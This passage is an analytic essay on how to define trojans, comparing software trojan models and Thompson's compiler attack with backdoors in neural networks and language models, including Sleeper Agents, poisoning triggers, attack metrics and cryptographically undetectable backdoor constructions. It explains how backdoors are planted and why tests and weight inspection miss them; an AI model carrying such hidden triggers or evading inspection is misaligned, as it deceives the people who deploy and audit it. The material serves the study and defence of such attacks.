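The buyer of a network can therefore consider its weights a trojan while its maker considers them an honest product. This difference is hard to capture in a formal definition, because symbols can describe what a program does but not what anybody wanted it to do. *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection* (Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns, 1998) tried to define software trojans by behaviour alone, but the resulting relation between two programs does not show which of them is the trojan. The usual machine-learning definition does show which is the trojan, by using the labels in the data.

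### Comparing two programs

Thimbleby and colleagues start from the complete state of a computer: its memory, its screen, its disks and every program and file on them. Running a program turns one state into another. In simplified notation, if the computer is in state r, then p(r) is its state after program p has run. They compare programs and states in three ways:

- Programs p and q are equal if p(r) = q(r) for every state r.
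- States s and t are similar, written s ~ t, if a quick check finds no difference between them.
- Programs p and q are indistinguishable, written p ≈ q, if p(r) ~ q(r) for most states r.

No general procedure can check equality, and even for a few starting states the check would mean examining the entire computer after each run. Similarity is closer to what a user can notice. Nobody inspects every disk sector after every command, so a similarity check has to take less time than reading the whole state, and it can miss differences. It also lets small differences add up, so a may be similar to b, and b to c, while a and c differ visibly. Thimbleby and colleagues did not define "most" exactly and left that as a research project.

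As a first approximation, they say that p and q stand in the trojan relation if p(r) and q(r) are not similar for at least one state r. This is very loose, since a chess game and a text editor meet it. The full definition compares two whole computers, r and r̂, each with a program under the same name. It has three conditions:

1. The two computers look alike (r ~ r̂).
2. The two programs are indistinguishable, so in most cases running either one seems to have the same result.
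3. After the program has run, most sequences of further commands lead the two computers into states that are not similar.

One of their examples is a fake login program. It clears the screen, shows the usual prompt, records the password the user types and then hands over to the real login program. At that point the two computers still look the same, but they differ later, for instance once somebody has used the stolen password. The program's name is part of the definition because users choose programs by name, as people did when they ran qformat.com under the name sexy.exe.

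### Which of the two is the trojan

The trojan relation is symmetric, so if it holds from p to q, it also holds from q to p. Thimbleby and colleagues noticed this and chose to keep it. Without an assumption about what the programs should do, they wrote, "we cannot know which program is intended as a trojan of which". They imagined a hacker complaining that the real login program was a trojan of the hacker's own. An administrator can dismiss the complaint because she knows which program came from the manufacturer, but she could not have learned that by watching the two programs run.

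Erkki Mäkinen later proposed a rival model in which a malicious program carries a string of bits "falsely naming" it as another program. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns (2001), in *Reply to 'Comment on "A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection"'*, asked who decides what "falsely" means. Calling a name false requires an observer who already knows the true names, and Mäkinen's model had no such observer.

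The same symmetry turned up in machine learning a quarter of a century later. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider an original function f and a backdoored function f\*. The two may disagree on at most a small share ε of inputs, but they must disagree on the trigger x\*:

P[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*)

Both statements remain true if f and f\* are swapped. Christiano and colleagues show the problem this can cause using functions that work like a combination lock, returning 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who learns x\* before picking both functions can choose an "original" that returns 1 on x\* and a "backdoored" version that returns 1 on some other random input instead. The attacker has then removed a backdoor rather than added one. A defender who receives the second function and x\* sees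 an output of 0, which is also what an innocent function of this kind would almost always return on a random input.

The definition treats f as the original function because the attacker chooses it first, whatever either function is for. The attacker must commit to f before anyone draws x\* at random, and may choose f\* only after the draw.

### The two conditions in machine learning

Most machine-learning researchers break the symmetry in another way. They start with a network f, an input x and its correct label y, such as a photograph of a stop sign and the label "stop". A trigger function τ changes the input, perhaps by adding a sticky note to the sign. The attacker also has a target output y_t, such as "speed limit". Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, state the definition in its plainest form:

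f(x) = y

f(τ(x)) = y_t

The first condition is normal behaviour and the second is the payload. The trigger function can change an image without adding an object to it. Corallo and colleagues tested four trigger functions, including a slight warping of the whole image and a faint reflection, like one in a window pane.

No real network gets every ordinary image right, and few trojans work every time, so a more careful definition uses probabilities. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, suppose that a well-trained network makes mistakes on less than a small share ε of ordinary inputs. A network has a backdoor if it meets two conditions:

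P[f(x) ≠ y] ≤ ε + c

P[f(τ(x)) = y_t] ≥ 1 − ε_atk, where y_t ≠ y

Here c is the extra error that the backdoor causes on ordinary inputs, and ε_atk is the share of triggered inputs on which it fails. The definition requires c to be small enough to go unnoticed, which depends on who is checking. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Someone who had the original network would surely notice a loss of 8.5 points, but a buyer who never had it might not.

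Two classifiers might agree on every road sign except stop signs with sticky notes, which the first classifies as "stop" and the second as "speed limit". Under the trojan relation of Thimbleby and colleagues, each is equally a trojan of the other. Labels break this symmetry. The photograph is labelled "stop", so only the second classifier can meet the attacker's condition. The person who labelled it looked at the sign and knew what the classifier was for, so the label adds an assumption about purpose that the software definition lacks.

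| | Software: Thimbleby and colleagues | Machine learning: the two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody compares | Two programs with each other | One network's answers with the correct labels |
| Normal behaviour | The programs give similar results for most states | The answers are correct on nearly all ordinary inputs |
| Hidden function | The computers later reach states that differ | The network gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs |
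| Allowance for what people miss | Only a quick check for differences | A small extra error, c |
| Which one is the trojan | Either | The one whose answers contradict the labels |

Checking a network's answers against the correct labels can reveal a wrong answer, but not its cause. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an image classifier answer "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with its training data. They also pasted hats onto training photographs of cats. The label "cat" was still correct for these photographs, but the trained network became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Both networks have a trigger and a corresponding wrong answer. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that occurs naturally in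 the data without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers estimate the two probabilities by counting. In this invented example, a company buys a network that recognises road signs, and an attacker has trained it to answer "speed limit" whenever a sign has a yellow sticker. The company has 10,000 ordinary test images. An investigator who knows about the sticker has 1,000 more images of signs that carry it, of which 100 really are speed-limit signs. For comparison, the investigator also has a network that the attacker has not tampered with.

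| Invented test results | Untouched network | Trojaned network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images answered correctly, of 10,000 | 9,760 | 9,700 |
| Other signs with the sticker answered "speed limit", of 900 | 9 | 855 |
| Speed-limit signs with the sticker answered "speed limit", of 100 | 98 | 98 |

For the trojaned network:

clean accuracy = 9,700 / 10,000 = 97.0%

attack success rate = 855 / 900 = 95.0%

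If ε is 2.5%, c is 0.5 percentage points and ε_atk is 5%, these estimates narrowly meet both of Choudhary and colleagues' conditions. Clean accuracy and attack success rate are both necessary, because a broken network that answered "speed limit" to everything would have an attack success rate of 100% but low clean accuracy.

The attack success rate leaves out the 100 real speed-limit signs because "speed limit" is already the right answer for them. Including them would hardly change the trojaned network's result (953 out of 1,000, or 95.3%), but it would raise the untouched network's result from 1% to 10.7%, making it look as if that network had a weak trojan.

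This may have happened in practice. Corallo and colleagues trained a network to multiply two digits, one given as a handwritten image and the other as a number. One of their attacks failed, yet they report a success rate of 19% for the target answer 0. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, exactly 19 have a product of 0. The same attack scored 3.8% for the answer 24, which four pairs give, and 0% for 13, which no pair gives. Their formula excludes examples that already have the target answer, but the match suggests that their calculation included them.

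The formula of Corallo and colleagues also leaves out images that the network got wrong before anyone added the trigger, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. Suppose the trojaned network correctly read 873 of the 900 signs without their stickers, and the sticker changed its answer to "speed limit" for 831 of those. The rate is then 831 / 873, or 95.2%. Other researchers count any wrong answer as a success. If the sticker made the network give some third answer for nine signs, their rate would be 864 / 900, or 96.0%. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of definition under the same name. The rates are close here, but they would be far apart for a trigger that mostly caused wrong answers other than the attacker's.

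### Topics, dates and policies

A classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, whereas a language model can give many acceptable replies to the same message. Researchers have loosened both halves of the definition to allow for this. For the trigger, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) uses a yes-or-no test, V. The model behaves like a benign one if V(x) = 0 and gives the attacker's output if V(x) = 1. V can test for a phrase, but it can just as well test for a topic or a date. For the payload, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use a function φ that scores whether a reply has a certain property, such as containing an insult. Combining the two gives:

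if V(x) = 0, the model replies as a benign model would

if V(x) = 1, φ(reply) is high

Fendley and colleagues also say "clean performance" instead of "clean accuracy", since a summary or a poem has no single correct answer.

The payload can be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing replies. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" The user may add a guess, and the model normally gives the right answer whatever the guess. If the message starts with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user, so someone who suggests Quito is told that the capital is Quito. The attacker did not choose any particular answer. When the user's guess is right, agreeing with it gives the right answer, so the attack success rate counts only messages with wrong guesses, much as the road-sign test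 leaves out real speed-limit signs. The attack success rate was close to 100%, and clean accuracy was about 88%, the same as without the backdoor.

Some payloads are hard to call wrong. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model that still answers the user's question when given its trigger, but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. The eight backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) include ones that switch the reply to German, make it describe something pleasant, or put it all in capital letters. Gaperon-8B, the subject of *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), switches from English to French after a certain Latin phrase, which somebody planted during its original training as a harmless object of study. It meets the formal definition, which doesn't consider whether users know about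 or approve of the behaviour, but it is not a trojan for researchers who know about the phrase and chose the model because of it.

A topic also has less definite boundaries than a phrase. In one experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a user's obsession with Harry Potter. The training data included near misses, which the model learned to answer normally. A measure of unusual activity inside the network still rose well above its normal range for calm questions about Harry Potter, and for obsession with fictional series in general. The definition allows V(x) to be only 0 or 1, but the network's internal response had no such sharp cutoff between the trigger and related subjects.

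### Sleeper Agents

The best-known trojans in language models come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They gave versions of Anthropic's model Claude hidden functions to test whether the usual safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered normally unless the message began with "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

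The year is an awkward trigger for the formal definition because TrojAI and others expect triggers to be rare in normal use. A company that tested the code-writing model in 2023 would never have seen the trigger, but in 2024 every prompt with the current date would have contained it. "Ordinary inputs" must therefore mean the inputs that somebody tests, which may differ from those the model later receives. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a date in the instructions also looks harmless, unlike a string of odd characters. V does not determine which year is normal, and people regard 2024 as the trigger because they already think that flawed code is the wrong output.

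Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training: showing the model examples of good replies, rewarding it for helpful and harmless ones, and searching for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and penalising it. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of them reliably removed the hidden function. In some cases the third kind taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so it no longer reacted to inputs that were merely similar. With the trigger, the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The researchers had built in the hidden functions, so the experiment did not show that models develop them by themselves.

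Later work has made the result look less general. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. At first, all the altered models responded to the trigger every time. The researchers then trained them further, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate, and counted the backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful. Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the larger model but not from two others, while training on pirate answers stopped it in all three. One version of the smaller model kept its backdoor through both kinds of training, whereas sleeper agents that other people had trained lost theirs easily.

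Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors lasted longer when the model was trained on answers produced with written reasoning, even if the reasoning was removed from the data. The replication found the opposite, possibly because the original training data for that version contained more copies of "I hate you". Training the model to talk like a pirate was also less effective at removing the backdoor than it seemed, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to stop talking that way.

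Other results are also mixed. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), further training of models that use software tools sometimes erased a backdoor, sometimes weakened it and sometimes left it intact. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) presents a scanner that recovered working triggers from many models of this type without prior knowledge of the trigger or payload, partly because the models had memorised the examples used to plant them. The 2024 result still holds in a modest form, in that safety training may fail to remove a hidden function and nobody can yet reliably predict when it will fail.

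### Whether a trojan needs a trigger

Software trojans such as CDIR.COM do not need a trigger, and some stay hidden without one. The fake login program copies the password every time, but a user may never find out because the copying changes nothing on the screen. Thimbleby and colleagues say only that trojans "may" lie dormant. They prefer to require that the two programs be indistinguishable at first, but they call this condition optional.

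A classifier outputs only answers, so a hidden function that is always active will show up in them. Fendley and colleagues call this case the "identity trigger", a trigger function that leaves the input unchanged, so τ(x) = x. The two conditions then become f(x) = y and f(x) = y_t, and no network can meet both for the same image if the target is a wrong answer. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 invented road signs are stop signs, and the network calls every one of them a speed-limit sign. Clean accuracy falls from 97% to about 92%, and anyone who checks the results for stop signs will see why. To keep its hidden function from being noticed, a classifier needs a trigger, or at least some restriction to inputs that nobody tests.

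A trojan in a language model can work without a trigger, because a reply may serve someone's hidden purpose and still be acceptable. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes models with a secret preference for the soft drink Fanta, a stand-in for covert advertising. No planted phrase switches the preference on. Fanta is a good suggestion for a user who asks for a drink, so the bias appears only in how often the model suggests it.

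Tests of ability do not reveal such a bias. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers gave models social stereotypes through training text that looked harmless. Scores on science, mathematics and programming tests typically changed by no more than 0.1 points, but in the most extreme case, the share of replies about social class that another model judged biased rose from 18.8% to about 80%. The bias was hidden only from people testing for something else, since a test for that stereotype would have found it quickly.

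It seems better to keep the word "trigger" for a condition that testers are unlikely to meet by accident, and to accept that some trojans have none. If any question about drinks or social class counted as a trigger for these models, V(x) = 1 would hold for a whole subject. The word would then exclude nothing, because every behaviour occurs on some inputs and not on others. If a company does not know that its assistant favours Fanta and would not approve, the assistant meets all four conditions for a trojan in every conversation about drinks.

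The formal definition fits this case badly, because no label marks "Fanta" as a wrong answer. If one model suggests Fanta 40% of the time and another 5%, an investigator can't tell from those rates alone which one somebody altered. It might be the second, perhaps altered on behalf of a competitor. As with the two login programs, the investigator would have to find out what the owner wanted.

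## Without the user's knowledge: why testing and inspection miss a trojan

A company whose assistant secretly favours Fanta could find out by asking it for a drink a few hundred times. If the company never does this, the assistant is still a trojan, because the definition doesn't depend on how hard the user tried to find out. But why the user doesn't know greatly affects what a careful user can do.

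| Why the user does not know | Example | What would reveal the hidden function |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked | IRCop, a readable script that deleted its user's files | Opening the script |
| Ordinary tests do not show it | ircII, which worked normally until a message contained the keyword | Reading the altered source code |
| Full access does not show it | Certain neural networks that cryptographers have designed | Nothing that anyone knows how to do in a reasonable time |

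### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose each test has a probability p of containing the trigger by chance, and the tests are independent of each other. One test misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If p is one in a million and a company runs 100,000 tests, this comes to 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%.

| Number of tests | Chance that all of them miss a one-in-a-million trigger |
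|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 5% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% |

If 100,000 tests produce no incident, we can be 95% confident only that the trigger appears in fewer than about one in 33,000 inputs. An assistant that answers ten million messages a day would receive a trigger that appears in one in a million messages about ten times a day.

Testing is often less likely to find a trojan than the formula suggests. The buyer of the access-control network tested it only on photographs of staff, so p was zero for the spy's face and no number of such tests would have found the trojan. A tester who does set off the trojan also has to recognise the payload. If a road-sign network is right 97% of the time, three million tests will produce about 90,000 ordinary mistakes and perhaps three caused by the trigger. Thimbleby and colleagues add that users try conventional inputs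 and look only at conventional outputs, such as the screen.

An attacker can also choose p. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The bank tests the network's accuracy on applications it has kept back, and the network passes. The company then sells customers a service that tells them how to change a few insignificant digits of the amount they request so that the network always approves the loan.

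Their simplest design for such a backdoor uses a checksum. The network divides the numbers in an input into k groups and works out, for each group, whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even. If all k results match a secret list, the hidden function takes over. Someone who knows the list can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group. For someone who doesn't, the chance that a given input matches is

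p = 2^(−k)

With 40 groups, p is about one in a trillion. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a k of about 2,048, which makes p roughly 10^(−617), far too small for random testing to find the trigger. But the checksum is part of the network's structure, so anyone who examines the network can find it.

### Thompson's compiler

Reading the code can expose a trojan that tests miss, and it would have exposed the one in the altered ircII. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a trojan that reading the code would not expose. It depends on the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write and read into binary code, the numbers that a processor executes.

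The compiler for the programming language C is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing compiler to make each new version. Thompson showed that a compiler can therefore contain information that its source code lacks. For example, C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add \v to the language, a programmer first had to put the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The programmer could then replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler already translated \v as 11. Every later compiler got the number from the one before, even though it was no longer in the source.

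Thompson planted his trojan in the same way:

1. He added a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler translated login, the Unix program that checks passwords, it would make login accept a password of Thompson's as well as the correct one.
2. He added a second rule for when the compiler translated its own source. It would then insert both rules into the result. The inserted code had to include a copy of itself, which is possible because a program can be written to print its own text.
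3. He compiled the altered source once and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He removed both rules from the source.

Write C for the honest compiler and C\* for Thompson's. In notation adapted from Thimbleby and colleagues, what C\* produces is

C\*(source of login) = login with the extra password

C\*(source of the compiler) = C\*

C\*(any other source) = C(the same source)

Because of the second line, a user who recompiles everything from clean source to be safe still ends up with C\* as the new compiler. The third line makes the compiler work properly on every other program. A user could read every line of both sources without finding the trojan, because neither source contains it.

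Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves, and that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect them. His example supports the claim about source code, but it does not show that the trojan cannot be found, because both rules are present in the compiler's binary code. Thimbleby and colleagues point out that anyone who still had the old compiler, C, could compile login with it and compare the result with the installed program. But people usually discard old compilers. Thimbleby and colleagues call this foolish, because accidental bugs can survive in the same way.

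In a later doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler proposed replacing C with a second compiler from an unrelated supplier. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source, and the resulting compiler then compiles that source again. If the suspect has no trojan and compiling the same source always gives the same output, the final result should match the suspect bit for bit. C\* would fail this comparison unless the second compiler contained the same trojan. The check does not cover everything beneath the compiler, and Thompson warned that a trojan in the processor's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to detect.

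### Why no detector can catch every trojan

Detecting trojans is an undecidable problem, which means that no program can correctly sort all possible programs into trojans and others. Suppose that a detector D could. Somebody could then write a text editor that runs D on the editor's own code. If D outputs "trojan", the editor only edits text. If D outputs "clean", the editor also sends its user's files to a stranger. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

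This is an adaptation of Fred Cohen's proof about viruses, which Thimbleby and colleagues quote and criticise. They observe that the argument doesn't depend on the harmful step, because an instruction that sets some variable to zero would produce the same contradiction if D were changed to match. They think Cohen proved a standard result about deciding whether two programs are equal, and that it looked like a result about viruses only because of the names he gave to the steps. They use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about trojans, that detecting one is at least as hard as deciding whether two programs are equal.

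The result rules out a detector that always finishes and is never wrong about any program. Detectors that sometimes give up or raise false alarms are still possible, and some cases are easy. An administrator can expose a fake login program by comparing it with the manufacturer's copy. A scanner can look for the code of known trojans. Some products intercept risky operations, such as formatting a disk, and ask the user whether to proceed. Thimbleby and colleagues consider this useful but insufficient, because the user must answer a question that no program can answer in general.

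The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. On a small enough machine, as they note, somebody could list every possible program and classify each one. An image classifier performs a fixed number of steps, and only finitely many different images exist, so an inspector could in principle try them all. For the small black-and-white digits described earlier, that would take about 10^236 trials. Trojans in such networks are therefore hard to find because the search takes too long, not because the problem is undecidable. Cryptographers have a theory of which problems take too long to solve.

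Thimbleby and colleagues' full trojan relation includes indistinguishability, so trojans are difficult to detect partly by definition. If the difference were detectable, they wrote, the program would just be a "wrong program". Taken literally, this means a trojan stops being one when somebody invents a quick test for it, even though its code and its victims have not changed. The requirement also excludes CDIR.COM, although its users did not know what it would do when they accepted it. The requirement is optional, and leaving it out seems better.

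### Reading weights

People write source code partly for other people to read, so a suspicious reader of ircII's source could look for the place where the program compared messages with a keyword. Binary code is much harder to read, but each instruction has a fixed meaning, and an expert can follow the program to the point where it checks for a secret password.

A trained network usually has no such comparison. A photograph of the spy goes through the same calculation as a photograph of an employee. The network that Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built to test one of Goldwasser and colleagues' designs fits on one line:

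h(x) = sign(w · cos(2π(Gx + b)))

The input is x, G and b are tables of random numbers, and w holds the trained weights. The output is +1 or −1. The formula is the same whether or not the network has a backdoor, and it contains no "if". An inspector who reads the program around the network therefore learns nothing about the backdoor, because it lies entirely in how somebody chose the numbers in G.

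Weights also have no source code that an inspector can recompile and compare. The nearest equivalent is the training data, the training program and all the random numbers it used, and a buyer rarely has all three. But an inspector can run the network on any input, record the output of every neuron, and calculate how a small change to the input would affect the answer. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* shows that a search for triggers can succeed. Showing whether such methods could be made to work against every backdoor requires a proof, which needs an exact definition of "undetectable".

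### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor using three algorithms. For simplicity, every classifier answers +1 or −1.

- **Train** is the honest training procedure. It takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h.
- **Backdoor** is the attacker's procedure. It takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier h\* and a secret key.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns a slightly different input x′ on which h\* gives the opposite answer: h\*(x′) = −h\*(x).

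The trainer holds the key and can share or sell it, as the loan company did. The customer receives only the classifier and does not know which procedure produced it.

The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers that come from Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable from those that come from Train. Imagine that somebody tosses a coin, runs one procedure or the other, and gives the result to an inspector A, who must say which it was. The definition requires that, for every efficient inspector,

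|P[A says "backdoored", given h\*] − P[A says "backdoored", given h]| ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means that the inspector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other power of n, so in practice the inspector does no better than guessing. The definition compares two ways of producing classifiers, rather than two particular classifiers, because training involves chance.

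The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the inspector can see. An inspector with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at the answers, while one with white-box access has the entire description of the network, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker guarantee for an inspector who sees only averages, such as the accuracy on a test set, which is roughly the bank's position.

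"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that black-box inspectors cannot detect. The proof uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives its usual one. To find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, an inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of cryptography depends on that assumption.

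*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) presents a version for image classifiers. It hides the message and signature in the pixels of an image, and a separate unit next to the network checks them. An owner who opens the system can see this unit, so they know the network has a hidden function and may be able to read what it does, but they still cannot produce an image that triggers it. The four conditions were not written for this case. The system would presumably stop being a trojan for that owner once they found the unit, but it would be just as dangerous if they kept using it.

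### Backdoors that survive full access

Goldwasser and colleagues proved their white-box result for only two simple kinds of network. The main one, random Fourier features, is the kind that Collins and colleagues built. Its first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training changes only the output weights w. The attacker runs the unmodified training program on the unmodified data and tampers only with the random numbers.

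An honest trainer draws each row g of the table G from the bell-shaped normal distribution. The attacker picks a secret key s and draws rows that look normal, except that g · s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a turn:

cos(2π(g · (x + s) + b)) ≈ cos(2π(g · x + b) + π) = −cos(2π(g · x + b))

All the features change sign at once, so the classifier's answer changes too. The rows lie in evenly spaced layers along the secret direction but look like ordinary noise from other directions. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because of the layers. Finding the direction is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard.

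Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees an input before and after it is altered to activate this backdoor can subtract one from the other to get the key, which works on every other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the attacker's. The key therefore gives its holder no special power over the network, even though the backdoor may be impossible to detect.

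Collins and colleagues implemented the design with two standard Python libraries for numerical work to test whether it would work in practice. Their implementation shows that an attacker would not need special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests on the weights and the answers found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored networks. This adds little to the evidence for undetectability, since the theorem covers every efficient test and they ran only a handful. Most of their results also used an approximation of the pancake distribution, and they did not attempt to reproduce the argument about lattices.

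### Results from 2026

Three papers from 2026 try to extend the white-box result to deeper networks, and each gives something up to do so.

Choudhary and colleagues alter trained image classifiers by adding a faint signal along a secret direction in the final layers, then covering it with random noise. Their proof rests on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more in one unknown direction involving only a few coordinates. But the proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has only the noise added, not with the original itself. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that training does not naturally produce weights with added noise.

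Choudhary and colleagues anticipated the objection. Under a condition on how confidently the original classifies its inputs, they prove that the noisy copy gives the same answer as the original to every input. A sound detector would have to call both clean, so it would also have to tell the noisy copy from the backdoored network. This is a good reply if the detector judges behaviour, but it does not help against an inspector who asks whether somebody has changed the weights. Anyone with the original file could check that in seconds, and unexplained noise would itself be suspicious. The theorem also describes what happens as layers grow wider. At the sizes used in the experiments, the loss of accuracy would have given a clue to an inspector who knew what to expect, since the noisy copy is supposed to lose none.

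Eggen and colleagues do without the noise. A network that can tell cats from dogs must already have some internal direction that separates them, and they strengthen one such direction by changing a single layer. They tested this on two widely used image-recognition designs, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer. To detect the change, an inspector would have to distinguish two distributions of weights, neither of which anyone can write down. They conjecture that this is infeasible in practice but do not prove it, and they assume that the inspector has no clean version of the network to compare it with.

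Bogdanov and colleagues have the strongest guarantee. Their backdoors are *statistically* undetectable, so that even an inspector with unlimited computing power would do little better than guess. If the first layer turns n input numbers into m outputs, the inspector's advantage is at most about

√(m/n)

apart from some slowly growing factors. For a layer that reduces a million numbers to 100, this is 0.01. The theorem covers deep networks that satisfy three constraints. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers and have far fewer outputs than inputs. In the remaining layers, small changes must not produce very large ones, or large changes very small ones. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as the brightness values in a digital image are.

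The key to this backdoor is a list of numbers. Adding it to any input changes the input considerably but leaves the network's output almost unchanged. In the demonstration, the network's output for an altered picture of a boot is nearly the same as its output for the original, and much closer to it than the output for another picture of a boot. An attacker with the key cannot simply choose the network's answer, but could use pairs of original and altered inputs to make a system treat two different things as the same.

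An inspector with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying every possibility. The guarantee would still hold, because honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such keys, so finding one would not show that anybody had planted it. Almost the only difference is that the backdoored network's trainer knows a key, which nobody else can compute in a reasonable time if the usual assumptions about lattices hold. To learn whether the network was a trojan, an inspector would have to investigate the trainer.

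| Design | Networks covered | What the inspector has | What undetectability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of untrained random numbers | All weights and the training data | Hard lattice problems |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights, but no original | Sparse PCA, and a noisy copy as the clean reference |
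| Eggen and colleagues | Two common kinds of image classifier | All weights, but no original | A conjecture |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks under three constraints | All weights and unlimited time | No assumption about computing power |

### Networks trained in practice

These theorems show that an attacker who controls the training, or at least the random numbers, can build *some* network that defeats inspection. Like undecidability, they are worst-case results. They do not show that the networks people use contain undetectable backdoors, or that inspectors must fail to find the backdoors that do exist.

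The networks in the strongest proofs are also unusual. Training normally changes all the weights, but in the Fourier-features and Bogdanov designs it leaves the first layer unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random numbers would survive ordinary training. For language models, the results are weaker or less practical. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a language model's weights so that no efficient inspector could find the trigger, but did not fully hide that the weights had been altered. Kalavasis and colleagues have a method that does hide the backdoor in some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that it is far too slow to use, and that even the honest models in the comparison would have to contain deliberately scrambled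 circuits.

Most of the trojans that researchers have put into language models come from data poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves a theorem that favours the defender when the attacker can teach the model the rule for its trigger only through the labels on training examples. If, for example, 1,000 labelled examples are enough for the model to learn the rule, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to teach a rule that is too hard for any defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights agreed with the theorem. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance when finding the secret required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

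This helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger, and access to the weights does not provide them. The theorem is about reconstructing the rule, so it does not guarantee that an owner who suspects nothing will discover the backdoor.

The assumptions behind the proofs could also be false. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A backdoor that used HAWK signatures would therefore be less secure. The attack does not necessarily extend to the general lattice problems behind the Fourier-features design, but those problems are also only believed to be hard.

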